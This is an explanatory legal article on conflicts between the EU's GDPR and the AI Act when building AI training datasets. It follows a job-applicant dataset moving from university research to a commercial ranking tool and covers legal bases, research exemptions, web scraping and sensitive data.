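# Conflicts between data protection law and AI law in building training datasets

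## The two laws and the kinds of conflict between them

Two European Union laws apply to AI training datasets that contain personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in application since 2018, governs any use of personal data, whatever the technology. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, governs AI systems and models, and also regulates the data used to build high-risk systems. The GDPR requires dataset builders to collect little, avoid sensitive attributes and delete what they no longer need. The AI Act calls for documented datasets that represent the people concerned, are well labelled and can be tested for bias. Lawyers noticed the conflict between these requirements while the AI Act was still a draft. The EU's legislators have since amended the AI Act and begun to revise the GDPR.

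Suppose a university team collects job applications to train a model that ranks applicants. Each application contains a name, an address and a work history, and often a photograph or a mention of a year out for illness or a post in a trade union. The team publishes its findings. Later, a company that makes recruitment software asks for the dataset to build a ranking model into a product. *Areas of Tension in the Application of AI and Data Protection Law* (Mona Winau, 2023) uses a similar case, a system for selecting job applicants. The case is a good test of the two laws because both apply fully and the people in the data have something to lose under either.

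### The GDPR

Personal data are any information about an identified or identifiable living person. A person is identifiable if someone could single them out by means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. Deleting the names from the applications therefore does not take them outside the law, because two employers and a graduation year will often be enough to single out an applicant. Winau adds that data can become personal later, when new information makes identification possible, and that the GDPR applies even if only a small amount of the data in an otherwise anonymous dataset is personal.

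Data protection law regulates "processing", which means any operation on personal data, including collection, storage, labelling and training. The controller is the person or body that decides why and how the processing happens, and is responsible for it. The university is the controller of its own collection. If the company takes a copy and uses it for its product, the company becomes a controller too.

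Every processing operation needs at least one of the six legal bases in Article 6: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interest. Private developers often invoke legitimate interest when they scrape training data from the web. To rely on it, the controller or a third party must pursue a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the rights of the people in the data must not outweigh it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, restates these three conditions in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026).

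Article 9 gives stronger protection to special-category data, which include data on ethnicity, health, religion, politics, trade-union membership and sexual orientation. It bans their use unless an exception applies. The ban covers the year of illness and the union post mentioned in the applications, even though nobody asked the applicants for either.

Article 5 contains the principles that hold for all personal data:

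- Lawfulness, fairness and transparency: the controller has a legal basis, treats people fairly and informs them.
- Purpose limitation: the controller fixes a purpose at the start and does not move to an incompatible one.
- Data minimisation: personal data must be adequate, relevant and no more than the purpose requires.
- Accuracy: the controller keeps the data correct and, where necessary, up to date.
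- Storage limitation: the controller keeps identifiable data no longer than the purpose requires.
- Integrity and confidentiality: the controller protects the data against loss, damage and unauthorised access.
- Accountability: the controller must be able to demonstrate that it follows the other principles.

Most of these are standards with no numerical limits. The controller has to work out how much data is "necessary" for the purpose of each operation. Winau notes that this test is still stricter than its predecessor in the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which required only that data be "not excessive".

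### The AI Act

Müge Fazlioglu's *EU AI Act* (2026) describes the AI Act as a product-safety regulation with a concern for individual rights built into it, whereas the GDPR directly protects a fundamental right. Under European product-safety law, which also covers lifts and toys, the legislature states essential requirements in general terms, standards bodies write the technical detail, and authorities presume that a manufacturer who follows the published standard complies. This kind of law regulates the product as a whole, while the GDPR regulates each processing operation.

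The provider is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, even free of charge. The deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority, except for personal purposes. In the example, the software company would be the provider and an employer that buys the ranking tool would be the deployer.

The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows two ways a system can fall into this class. Under Annex I, which lists product laws, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party safety assessment. Under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as the selection of job applicants, a system is high-risk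 unless its provider shows that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exception does not apply if the system profiles people, which means automatically evaluating their personal characteristics, as a model that ranks applicants by their work history does.

The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, which include large language models. It defines them by their ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently and to fit into many downstream systems. Article 10, the Act's main rule on datasets, does not apply to these models on their own. It applies once someone builds a high-risk system, and a company that built its ranking tool on a language model would be the provider of such a system.

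Article 10 covers three kinds of data. Providers use training data to fit the system's learned parameters, validation data to evaluate the trained system and tune its other settings, and testing data to check the system independently before it reaches the market. For all three, the provider must have governance practices that suit the system's purpose. These practices cover design choices; the origin of the data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection; labelling, cleaning and other preparation; assumptions about what the data measure; and whether enough suitable data exist. The provider must also examine the data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, take measures against those biases, and identify any gaps in the data that prevent compliance.

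The Act requires datasets to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. They must have appropriate statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used, and reflect the geographical, behavioural and functional setting of that use. A provider may meet these criteria with a combination of datasets. The 2021 draft required data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete" without qualification, which some critics thought technically impossible. The qualifying words in the final text avoided part of the conflict with the GDPR, because requiring complete data leaves less room for minimisation than requiring sufficient data.

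The Act leaves it to harmonised standards to define when data is sufficiently representative, and these standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. The GDPR's open terms get their meaning from EDPB guidance, national authorities, courts and the controller's own weighing of each case. Winau objected that the draft did not require the standards bodies and the EDPB to consult each other. The two groups of experts could therefore define "enough data" differently.

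### From draft to amended law

The dates matter because the two laws do not yet weigh equally on the example.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | The GDPR starts to apply |
| 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 13 June 2024 | Date of the adopted AI Act, which enters into force on 1 August |
| 8 July 2026 | Date of the adopted AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the AI Act |
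| 27 July 2026 | The AI Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application of the AI Act |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for Annex III uses, including applicant selection |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in products under Annex I |

Under the original timetable, the duties for applicant-ranking systems would have started on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the adopted text of the AI Omnibus, attributes the delay to missing standards and to member states' slowness in setting up their authorities. The company in the example is already bound by the GDPR, but until December 2027 it can only prepare for Article 10. Under a grace period confirmed in a recital, if the company lawfully puts its ranking tool on the market before the cut-off date, it may keep selling the same model without meeting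 the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

Academics criticised the AI Act's relation to the GDPR before the Act was adopted. Nathalie Smuha and colleagues complained in 2021 that the draft left this relation unclear. Two years later, Winau argued that it was not enough for the laws to coexist and that the legislature itself had to strike the balance. At that stage, only the AI Act was expected to change. It has since been revised for the first time, and the GDPR is now being amended, chiefly through the Data Omnibus, a separate proposal with rules on using personal data for AI. Laura Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, reported on 3 December 2026 that this proposal was still in the legislative process. A smaller change, which would spare some mid-sized companies the GDPR's record-keeping duty, passed the Parliament on 24 November and awaits the Council.

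### Which law prevails

The 2021 draft of the AI Act had no article on the GDPR, and only its explanatory memorandum mentioned that the new law would leave data protection law untouched. The 2024 Act has such a rule in Article 2(7), which the AI Omnibus rewrote. The amended article provides that EU data protection law applies to personal data processed in connection with the AI Act's rights and obligations, and that the Act "shall not affect" the GDPR, "without prejudice to" Articles 4a and 59 of the AI Act.

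"Without prejudice to" means "leaving intact", so the AI Act leaves the GDPR intact. This general rule in turn leaves Articles 4a and 59 of the AI Act intact. Article 4a allows the use of special-category data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. Article 59 concerns the re-use of personal data in regulatory sandboxes, which are trial schemes under an authority's supervision. (The 2024 version of the rule referred to Article 10(5) instead of Article 4a. The AI Omnibus deleted Article 10(5) and moved its content into Article 4a, with a wider reach.) Neither article exempts anyone from the GDPR. The conditions in Article 4a apply in addition to the GDPR's rules, and Fazlioglu points out that sandbox participants still need a legal basis under the GDPR.

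Article 2(7) of the AI Act prevents that Act from displacing the GDPR, as Markus Wünschelbaum explains in *Without Prejudice to What?* (October 2026). Without the clause, a lawyer would probably apply two old maxims, that a later law displaces an earlier one and that a specific law displaces a general one, and both favour the AI Act. Neither law outranks the other. The EDPB (2026) reports that respondents to a consultation on the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, welcomed the Board's confirmation that those two laws have equal rank and need to be read compatibly. The same should hold for the AI Act, which is also a regulation of the Parliament and Council. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights ranks above all three laws. It protects personal data in Article 8 and binds the legislature too.

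A provider therefore cannot answer a GDPR complaint by citing Article 10 alone, though the article can still be relevant. On Wünschelbaum's account, the GDPR remains the framework for weighing interests, and other digital laws enter it in one of three roles: they may create a legal obligation that serves as a legal basis, supply a value judgement for the weighing, or narrow the choice of legal bases. A rule that serves as a legal basis must itself define the scope of the interference with people's data. Article 10 mentions no types or quantities of personal data, so it fits the second role more naturally. If the provider relies on legitimate interest, the legislature's demand for representative data counts in its favour, but an authority may still find that it took too much data.

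Winau had reached a similar result from the principle of data minimisation. What is "necessary" depends on the purpose, which here is to train a high-risk system, so the criteria of Article 10 help to determine what is necessary. Article 10 in turn has to be read with minimisation in mind. The method is persuasive, but it is less helpful to a team deciding whether to collect the date of birth, because it identifies the factors to weigh without settling how much each should count. Wünschelbaum works for the Hamburg data protection authority but writes in a personal capacity, and the judgments behind the argument concern the GDPR's relation to other laws. More official guidance is coming. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, recalled in their joint opinion on the AI Omnibus that the EDPB and the Commission were writing joint guidelines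 on the two laws. Isabelle Roccia (2026), in *A view from Brussels*, reported in June that these would cover bias detection and that a final version could follow by the end of the year.

### Four kinds of conflict

A "conflict" between the GDPR and the AI Act can mean any of four things, each with a different remedy.

The two laws conflict in the strict sense when they impose contradictory duties, so that nobody can obey both. This would happen if the AI Act obliged the company to keep every application for ten years while the GDPR obliged it to erase each one after two. Article 10 contains no such retention rule. The closest real example concerns the logs that high-risk systems must produce, rather than training data. Fazlioglu observes that these logs may retain personal data and so complicate a person's right to have that data erased. But the GDPR's right to erasure gives way where a legal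 obligation requires the processing. Contradictions are rare mainly because both laws use flexible terms, such as "necessary" and "sufficiently representative", and some dataset can nearly always satisfy both. Winau accordingly concluded that the two laws do not conflict in general, only in particular provisions applied to particular operations.

Far more often, the two laws pull in opposite directions. The university team wants more applications from people over sixty so that the model ranks them reliably, but data minimisation limits the team to the data that training requires. The team can satisfy both laws, but neither sets the number of applications, so the team must decide on one and be able to defend that decision afterwards. For some techniques and purposes, a smaller dataset gives a more accurate system, so the conflict is also weaker than it first appears.

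A missing permission is a less frequent but more serious kind of conflict. The company must examine whether its model disadvantages applicants of a particular ethnic origin, yet the GDPR bans the use of data on ethnic origin unless an exception applies. Careful sampling cannot replace that exception. After the AI Act's adoption, the European Parliament's *Algorithmic discrimination under the AI Act and the GDPR* (2025) said that the Act allowed sensitive data to be used for work on bias, but that the GDPR seemed "more restrictive" and the resulting uncertainty might require new legislation or guidance. New legislation followed in Article 4a, which extends the permission beyond providers of high-risk systems to deployers and to other systems and models. It has not satisfied everyone. Stephan Geering, a compliance officer at the education-software company Blackboard, told the conference Roccia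 covered that "the balance isn't quite right yet".

Split responsibility arises because the GDPR binds controllers, while the AI Act binds mainly providers and deployers. The company has to document why the university originally collected the data, but the university may never have recorded that purpose in a form the company can use. One body can hold several roles. Winau notes that provider and user may each be a controller, alone or jointly, and that a provider may also be only a processor, acting on the user's instructions. But a dataset that moves from a laboratory to a business usually passes from one set of duties to another, so this kind of conflict is common in research, though seldom noticed until the transfer. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and help it needs from them. The Act's list of what they might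 supply includes models, tools, services and components, but does not mention datasets. Whether the Act binds the university depends on its exclusions for scientific research.

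## Which rules apply to a research dataset

The AI Act does not apply to most scientific research, while the GDPR does apply but relaxes some of its rules for researchers. A university can therefore train a model without any duties under the AI Act and still be responsible under the GDPR for every application in the dataset. Its obligations change under both laws once the dataset leaves the university, though not at the same moment.

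### Research under the AI Act

Article 2 of the AI Act contains two exclusions for research, and the AI Omnibus changed neither. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models, and their output, if they were developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. This exclusion has no time limit. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work, by companies as well as universities, but only before the system or model reaches the market or goes into service.

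The exclusion is meant to support innovation and respect the freedom of science, according to *Recital 25* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Under the same recital, any other AI system that researchers use in their work remains subject to the Act. The Act therefore excludes the team's experimental ranking model but covers a commercial AI tool that the team buys to extract text from the applications.

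The exclusion can end even if the model is never sold. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use in the EU. If the university's personnel office used the model to shortlist candidates for a lectureship, the university would become both provider and deployer of a high-risk system. Article 2(8) also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a trial on an employer's actual vacancies needs a separate check. Pistillo reads the provisions as complementary, so that internal use brings a system under the Act unless its sole purpose is scientific research, while work before that use stays outside the Act. But Pistillo treats the question as open, and Interoperable Europe, a European Commission website, reports that stakeholders have asked for more detail on how the research exemptions work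 in practice.

Neither exclusion mentions datasets. A dataset is not an AI system or a model, and Article 10 regulates datasets only by placing duties on providers of high-risk systems. The same applications can therefore fall outside the AI Act in one project and be subject to Article 10 in another.

### Research under the GDPR

The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) give the fullest official account of the GDPR's relaxations. The Board adopted them in April as a draft for consultation, which closed on 25 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on guidelines* (2026).

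A controller that wants to use the relaxations must show that its work is genuinely scientific. The EDPB asks six things:

- Does the team work methodically?
- Does it follow the ethical standards of its field?
- Does it share its results and open them to criticism?
- Does it choose its questions and methods independently?
- Does it aim to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing?
- Could it contribute something new to science, or apply existing knowledge in a new way?

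The Board presumes that work meeting all six criteria is research, and anyone whose work does not meet them all must justify calling it research. In one of the Board's examples, a start-up studies bias in generative AI with a university, under ethical review, and publishes a peer-reviewed paper. The study counts as research even though the company may use the results commercially. A retailer that analyses its customers' purchases to plan its marketing is not doing research.

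The GDPR's test for research differs from the AI Act's, so a team has to check its status under each law separately. If a start-up built a model both for a study and for its own products, the work could count as research under the GDPR, but the model would not meet Article 2(6) of the AI Act, which requires scientific research and development to be its "sole purpose". Conversely, a company's routine work on an unreleased product falls outside the AI Act under Article 2(8) but does not qualify for the GDPR's relaxed rules for research.

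All the relaxations depend on safeguards under Article 89(1) of the GDPR. Researchers should use anonymous data if it serves the purpose, pseudonymised data if it does not, and directly identifying data only where strictly necessary. A ranking model can be trained without applicants' names, so the team should separate them from the work histories before training. Depending on the risk, the team may also need ethics review, a secure environment for accessing the data, or contractual limits on re-use.

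For datasets, the most important relaxation concerns purpose. A controller must ordinarily test whether a new use of data is compatible with the original purpose. Under Article 5(1)(b), scientific research is presumed compatible, so an employer may pass old applications to the university without the test. The employer and the university each still need a legal basis and, for special-category data, an exception under Article 9. The EDPB expects the original legal basis to carry over in many cases if it was a public task or legitimate interest. Consent and legal obligations are less likely to carry over, because the new use may exceed what the person agreed to or the law required. If data collected for research are later put to a non-research use, the controller must do the compatibility test.

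Article 5(1)(e) allows longer storage for data that the controller keeps solely for research. The team may keep the applications after its paper appears so that others can check the results, and for later projects. It must set the storage period, or the criteria for it, in advance and name the area of future research. "Research on automated hiring" would probably be specific enough, but "scientific research" would not. The EDPB does not require a complete research plan, but it expects the later work to be reasonably foreseeable and the team to review regularly which data it still needs.

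The duty to inform people depends on where the data came from. If applicants send their documents directly to the team, Article 13 requires the team to inform them at that point, and again before it uses the data for a new research purpose. If employers supply the applications, Article 14 requires the team to inform the applicants unless doing so is impossible, takes disproportionate effort or would seriously impair the research. According to the EDPB, signs of disproportionate effort include a large number of people, outdated contact details and data more than ten years old. However, the EDPB reads the exceptions narrowly and still expects a public notice, for instance on a website.

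The EDPB also warns controllers that expect to re-use data for research not to knowingly delete contact details. This is hard to reconcile with data minimisation, which favours deleting them once the study no longer needs them. The best compromise is probably to store the contact list separately from the research data, with its own access controls.

Under Article 17(3)(d), a controller may refuse a request for erasure if granting it would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. This exception is less helpful for large training datasets, because the EDPB wants controllers to decide each request individually and considers refusal easier to justify when a study has few participants and each one matters to the result. A team with fifty thousand applications will struggle to show that it needs a particular one. People may also object to processing based on a public task or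 legitimate interest. Researchers can refuse the objection if the processing is necessary for a task in the public interest, which in the EDPB's view may include private research.

The rules also vary between member states. Article 89(2) lets the EU and its member states restrict several rights, including access, correction and objection, when exercising them would seriously impair research. Denmark, Finland and Italy are among the EDPB's examples. National laws also provide Article 9 exceptions for research with sensitive data, such as section 27 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, and may add conditions for health, genetic and biometric data. Data collection that is lawful without explicit consent in one member state may therefore require it in another. The EU-level rules may change too, because the Data Omnibus proposal contains its own description of scientific research.

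### The applicant dataset in three stages

In the first stage, the university trains a model for a paper. The university is the controller, and in the EDPB's view its researchers normally act under its authority. *PETLP* (Oh, Vrakas and colleagues, 2025), a compliance framework for research with social media data, argues that researchers should count as joint controllers with their institutions because they choose the methods. A data protection authority is more likely to follow the EDPB. A recruitment company that only funds the study is not a controller, but it may become a joint controller if it helps decide why and how the team uses the data, even if it never sees an application.

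GDPR duties begin with the first application the team collects. The team needs a legal basis, a notice to applicants and security measures. It probably also needs a data protection impact assessment, which is a written analysis of the risks to the people in the data. Oh and colleagues consider one effectively mandatory for AI research on social media, because this research is large in scale, combines datasets and uses new technology. Much the same applies to a large collection of job applications. Under the AI Act, there is no provider yet, and Article 4a is addressed to providers and deployers, so the team cannot assume that it may rely on that article to test for bias.

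In the second stage, the university publishes the dataset and is the controller for that publication. Anyone who downloads the data for their own purposes becomes a separate controller. The presumption of compatibility covers disclosure to other researchers, but it is poorly suited to an open download page, which a recruitment company can use as easily as another university. The EDPB notes that publishing directly identifying data is normally appropriate only in certain fields, such as research on politicians, or with consent.

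Controlled access is easier to defend. In one of the EDPB's examples, a public agency holds data on pupils. Researchers apply with a research plan, sign confidentiality agreements and work remotely in a secure environment, from which they can download only aggregated data. The university could at least require a named research project and forbid re-identification and commercial use. It must also tell the applicants whose data it holds about any new partners they could not reasonably have expected to receive that data. Sharing the dataset does not make the university a provider under the AI Act, because it has not released an AI system. If it also released the trained model, it would have to reconsider whether Article 2(6) applies.

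In the third stage, the company trains a commercial ranking model on the dataset. It alone decides the purpose and means, so it is an independent controller from the moment it receives a copy. The EDPB reaches the same conclusion about a drug company that joins a research consortium and later develops a product by itself. The company's project would probably fail several of the six criteria, and the presumption of compatibility would then no longer apply. The university should carry out the compatibility test before it hands over the data.

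Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists factors for deciding whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one, including the link between the purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the consequences for the people and the safeguards. The transfer would have difficulty passing this test. The applicants' data were collected for a study, the company wants to sell a tool that ranks other job seekers, and some applications mention illness or union work. Getting new consent or using truly anonymous data would be safer. The company also needs its own legal basis, an Article 9 exception for any special-category data and a way to inform the applicants.

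The company becomes a provider when it puts the tool on the market or into service. Until then, Article 2(8) excludes its development work from the AI Act, but this only postpones the duties that apply to the dataset. A company that releases its tool after 2 December 2027 will have to justify its data under Article 10, even if it chose them a year or more earlier.

### What a dataset publisher owes a later provider

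To justify those data, the company needs information that only the university has. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires a written agreement between a provider and its suppliers, which may help the company get that information. The article's list of supplies includes components, and in 2026 the European Parliament and Council added AI models, but not datasets.

It is unclear whether a dataset is a "component". Recital 103 of the AI Act counts data among free and open-source AI components, and a provider would struggle to comply with Article 10 without information about its data. But the duty covers things "used or integrated in" a high-risk system, and a training dataset is used to build the system but need not be part of the finished product. The legislature also added models without adding datasets. The purpose of the rule favours including datasets, so a university that gives one directly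 to a company would be wise to sign an agreement.

The paragraph exempts third parties that make tools, services, processes or components, other than general-purpose AI models, publicly accessible under a free and open-source licence. A university that published its dataset under such a licence would not need an agreement with later providers, even if a dataset counts as a component. But recital 102 describes these licences as allowing users to freely access, use, modify and redistribute the material, which a research-only licence with an application procedure does not allow.

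By using the access controls that make publication defensible under the GDPR, the university can therefore lose the AI Act's exemption. It should accept this, because agreeing on documentation is a small burden compared with unlawfully disclosing job applications, and an open licence does not remove any GDPR duty.

Article 25(2) places a heavier duty to cooperate on the initial provider of an AI system that someone else turns into a high-risk system, unless the initial provider clearly ruled out such a change. Under the 2026 amendment, this duty covers technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A university that has released only data does not have this duty.

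The company will have to comply with Article 10 regardless of what the law requires of the university. During collection, the university can easily record most of the information the company will need, and some of it is impossible to reconstruct later.

| Subject in Article 10 | What the university should record |
|---|---|
| Origin and original purpose | Who supplied the applications and when, the legal basis, and the notice that applicants received |
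| Labelling and cleaning | Instructions to labellers, changes to the data, and records removed with the reasons |
| Assumptions about what the data measure | Whether a "good" applicant means one whom an employer interviewed, hired or later promoted |
| Representativeness and setting | Countries, languages, sectors and types of job, and the groups of applicants as far as the team lawfully knows them |
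| Biases and gaps | Tests and their results, groups too small to test, and fields deleted to protect privacy |

### Territorial reach

Whether the AI Act applies depends on where a system is sold or used. *Article 2*, which INNOQ reproduces online, covers providers that put systems on the EU market or into service there, wherever they are established. It also covers deployers in the EU, and providers and deployers elsewhere if people use the system's output in the EU. A Canadian company that trained its model only on Canadian applications would be a provider under the Act if it sold the tool in France.

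The GDPR applies to the activities of a controller's establishment in the EU, wherever the people in the data live. An Italian university must comply even if all its applicants are in Brazil. Under Article 3(2), a controller with no establishment in the EU is covered only if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. Oh and colleagues therefore describe the GDPR too broadly when they say it applies to any processing of data about people in the EU, regardless of where the researchers are. A foreign laboratory that only downloads a dataset may not be covered, but the university that gave it access must still follow the GDPR's rules on transfers to other countries.

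### The United Kingdom, South Korea and Brazil

Other countries draw the line around research differently, and this affects who should build a dataset and in what form.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU and amended it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the amended law, research counts as scientific if it can reasonably be described that way, whether or not it is commercial. A company's development work is therefore more likely to qualify for the research relaxations than under the EDPB's six criteria. In its 2023 white paper on AI, the government proposed relying on existing regulators and shared principles instead of a general statute like the AI Act.

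South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, includes hiring among its "high-impact" uses. The country's Personal Information Protection Act lets controllers process pseudonymised data for scientific research, including privately funded research, without individuals' consent. This gives a dataset builder a strong reason to pseudonymise early. In the EU, pseudonymisation is a safeguard, and the builder still needs a legal basis for processing the data.

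Brazil's General Data Protection Law has a separate legal basis for studies, but only public or non-profit research bodies can use it. The university could use this basis for the applicant dataset, but the company would need another, such as consent or legitimate interest, even if its methods were scientific. Brazil's Senate passed a general AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.

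## Permission to collect personal data

Research status relaxes several GDPR rules, but it does not give a team permission to collect personal data. Every controller still needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 before collection begins. For training data, the realistic choices are consent, a public task and legitimate interests. The right one depends mainly on who collects the data and whether they can contact the people it describes.

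### Consent and public task

Under the GDPR, consent has to be a free, specific, informed and unambiguous choice, and the person may withdraw it at any time. Consent works best where the team deals with people directly. For example, the university could invite job seekers to upload old applications, explain the study and ask for their agreement. The same request is harder to defend if it comes from an employer about to decide on the application, because applicants may fear that refusing will count against them. If someone withdraws consent, earlier training remains lawful, but the team must stop using the application and usually has to delete it, so the dataset can lose records at any time.

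GDPR consent differs from the consent that an ethics committee requires before someone takes part in a study. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a May draft of changes to the GDPR, makes the same distinction in a recital. The university can therefore ask applicants for ethical consent and still use a public task as its legal basis.

Scrapers can rarely rely on consent. In its draft guidelines on web scraping, the EDPB points out that scrapers have no direct relationship with the people whose pages they copy and most probably cannot identify and ask them all. Publishing a page does not amount to consent to scraping. A website's lack of a robots.txt file, which tells crawlers which pages to avoid, does not count as its users' consent either.

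Public universities usually rely on the public task basis. Article 6(1)(e) allows processing that is necessary for a task in the public interest, if EU or national law provides a basis for the task. A statute that makes research part of a university's mission will often provide that basis, but the team must still show that it needs these particular data for the research. Public authorities cannot use legitimate interest for their own tasks, so a public university cannot easily switch to another basis if its statute is too vague. A private university may be able to choose between public task and legitimate interest, depending on national law. The company has no public task and must use consent or legitimate interest.

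### Legitimate interest applied to a scraped corpus

Suppose the company builds its ranking tool on a language model. To help the model handle the many ways people describe their work, the company wants to fine-tune it, which means training it further on specialised text. It plans to scrape this text from public CVs, personal websites and career forums.

The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024, applied the legitimate-interest test to AI models in general. Its draft Guidelines 03/2026, from 7 July 2026, apply the test to scraping for generative AI. The draft was open for comment until 30 October and may still change. Under the EDPB's general *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), final since 10 November, legitimate interest is neither a last resort nor a default for controllers who find other bases too demanding. The company must assess all three conditions in writing before it starts to scrape.

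The company must have a legitimate interest, meaning a broader benefit that it seeks from the processing. The interest must be lawful, precisely stated and real at the time, which rules out collecting data in case it becomes useful. Opinion 28/2024 gives a conversational assistant, fraud detection and better detection of security threats as possible examples. "Reading work histories accurately for a recruitment tool now in development" would probably be precise enough, but "improving our AI" would not. For a general-purpose model with undecided uses, the EDPB recommends describing the objective of its development, including whether it is commercial or scientific. Most serious projects can meet this condition.

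To pass the necessity test, the company must show that scraping would serve its interest and that no less intrusive method would work equally well. Large datasets can pass, since data minimisation does not prohibit training on them. But the EDPB thinks that narrow collection criteria may be "crucial" and suggests pseudonymised or synthetic data as alternatives. The company should therefore decide what it wants the model to learn. The model could learn the vocabulary of occupations from job advertisements, which contain very little personal data. To learn how whole careers develop, it would need CVs, but it would hardly need the names, photographs and telephone numbers on them.

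**Balancing.** The company then weighs its interest against the rights of the people in the corpus. They have an interest in controlling text that they published for another purpose, and in writing online without a sense of surveillance. Their side weighs more if the data are sensitive, concern children or come from indiscriminate collection. The EDPB adds a consequence specific to AI: with current techniques, developers cannot easily delete a person's data from a trained model. (Whether the model itself contains personal data is a separate question.)

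Whether a developer may collect personal data depends largely on what people could reasonably expect. In one of the EDPB's examples, a person uploads data to an open platform that allows scraping and tells its users about it, so the person can expect developers to use the data. In another, the platform blocks crawlers and forbids the use of its users' data for AI, so the person cannot expect it. A privacy notice alone does not create an expectation. A designer who posts a CV on an open website wants strangers to read it, but may not expect a company to use it to train a tool that could later rank the designer's own job applications, and the company should not assume otherwise.

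If people's rights outweigh the company's interest, it can add safeguards and weigh the two sides again. It could leave out pages behind a login, limit the years it covers, publish a list of scraped sites and let people opt out before collection begins. It could also remove duplicate text, which makes a model less likely to memorise a passage. Only measures that go beyond existing legal duties are supposed to count. This rule is hard to apply because the EDPB treats excluding certain categories of data both as part of data minimisation, which is already a legal duty, and as a mitigating measure. A company that wants its safeguards to count should include some that are clearly voluntary, such as letting people opt out without giving a reason.

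Two of the EDPB's examples show the extremes. A developer that collects public voice recordings for a voice generator, with no extra protection against misuse, fails the test. A developer that collects text will generally pass if it uses only open sources where people have manifestly made the content public, respects copyright, limits memorisation, helps people exercise their rights and names its sources. Most corpora fall between the two. People write about their colleagues and relatives as well as themselves, and a crawler often cannot distinguish what they wrote about themselves from what they wrote about others.

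### What scraping collects, and how to limit it

Rachel Hong and colleagues audited DataComp CommonPool in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025). The public dataset contains 12.8 billion images with accompanying text, scraped from web pages crawled between 2014 and 2022. The team searched about 0.1 per cent of the dataset and validated what it found. This part contained thousands of images with identifying information, including passports, credit cards and birth certificates. It also contained more than 800 job application documents, such as CVs and cover letters, which the team connected to real people through LinkedIn and other searches. Some of the CVs disclosed a disability or the applicant's race.

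CommonPool's creators had used software to blur faces, but Hong and colleagues found more than 800 unblurred faces in a sample and estimated that the software had missed 102 million in the whole collection. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how typical the sample was. The job applications show, without extrapolation, that applicants' documents can end up in a public training set even though nobody set out to collect them.

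The risk is greatest in untargeted scraping, where software follows every link it finds and the controller knows little about what it is collecting. The EDPB therefore recommends measures at each stage, which the company could apply as follows.

| Stage | Recommended measure | Application to the company's corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Consider synthetic data | Write or generate fictional CVs for part of the training |
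| Before | Set precise criteria and map the data | Choose sites, languages and years in advance |
| Before | Exclude unnecessary data and risky types of site | Leave out patient forums, location data and sites used mainly by children |
| Before | Exclude sites that clearly oppose scraping | Skip job boards that use robots.txt or CAPTCHAs to keep crawlers out |
| Before and during | Prefer reliable sources and record the date | Note when each CV was copied, since it will soon be out of date |
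| During and after | Filter by format | Remove telephone and social-security numbers |
| After | Replace, anonymise or pseudonymise data where feasible | Put placeholders where names stood |
| Before training | Validate the data | Check formats and the accuracy of random samples |

If the company downloads a corpus that someone else scraped, it will be a separate controller and will still need its own legal basis for re-using the data. If the company hires a contractor to collect data and specifies the sources and types, the company will generally be the controller and the contractor may be a processor. If the two set the collection criteria together for a shared project, they can be joint controllers.

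### Sensitive data collected by accident

Even careful filters will miss some mentions of illness, religion or union membership. Legitimate interest does not lift the ban in Article 9, so the company also needs an exception for these data. One exception covers data that a person has manifestly made public, which may include a union position listed on the person's own CV. The exception would not cover a forum post about a colleague's depression.

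A scraper often discovers sensitive data only after copying them, when it may already have broken the law. As a possible solution, the EDPB turns to *GC and Others* (C-136/17), a 2019 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on search engines. The Court held that the ban applies to a search engine's operator, but only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the operator has to check a search result for a person's name when that person asks. The Board considers that the same reasoning may help a developer if:

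- the scraping has relevant similarities with the work of a search engine;
- any sensitive data are incidental and residual, meaning that the developer did not want them and tried to avoid them;
- the developer cannot readily tell whether the corpus contains such data, and so cannot prevent their collection;
- the developer does what it can to prevent their spread.

The last condition applies throughout the model's life. The developer must filter data before collection, delete sensitive data as soon as it finds them or receives a plausible request, test whether attackers can extract them from the model, and monitor and filter the output. It must also be able to prove that these measures work.

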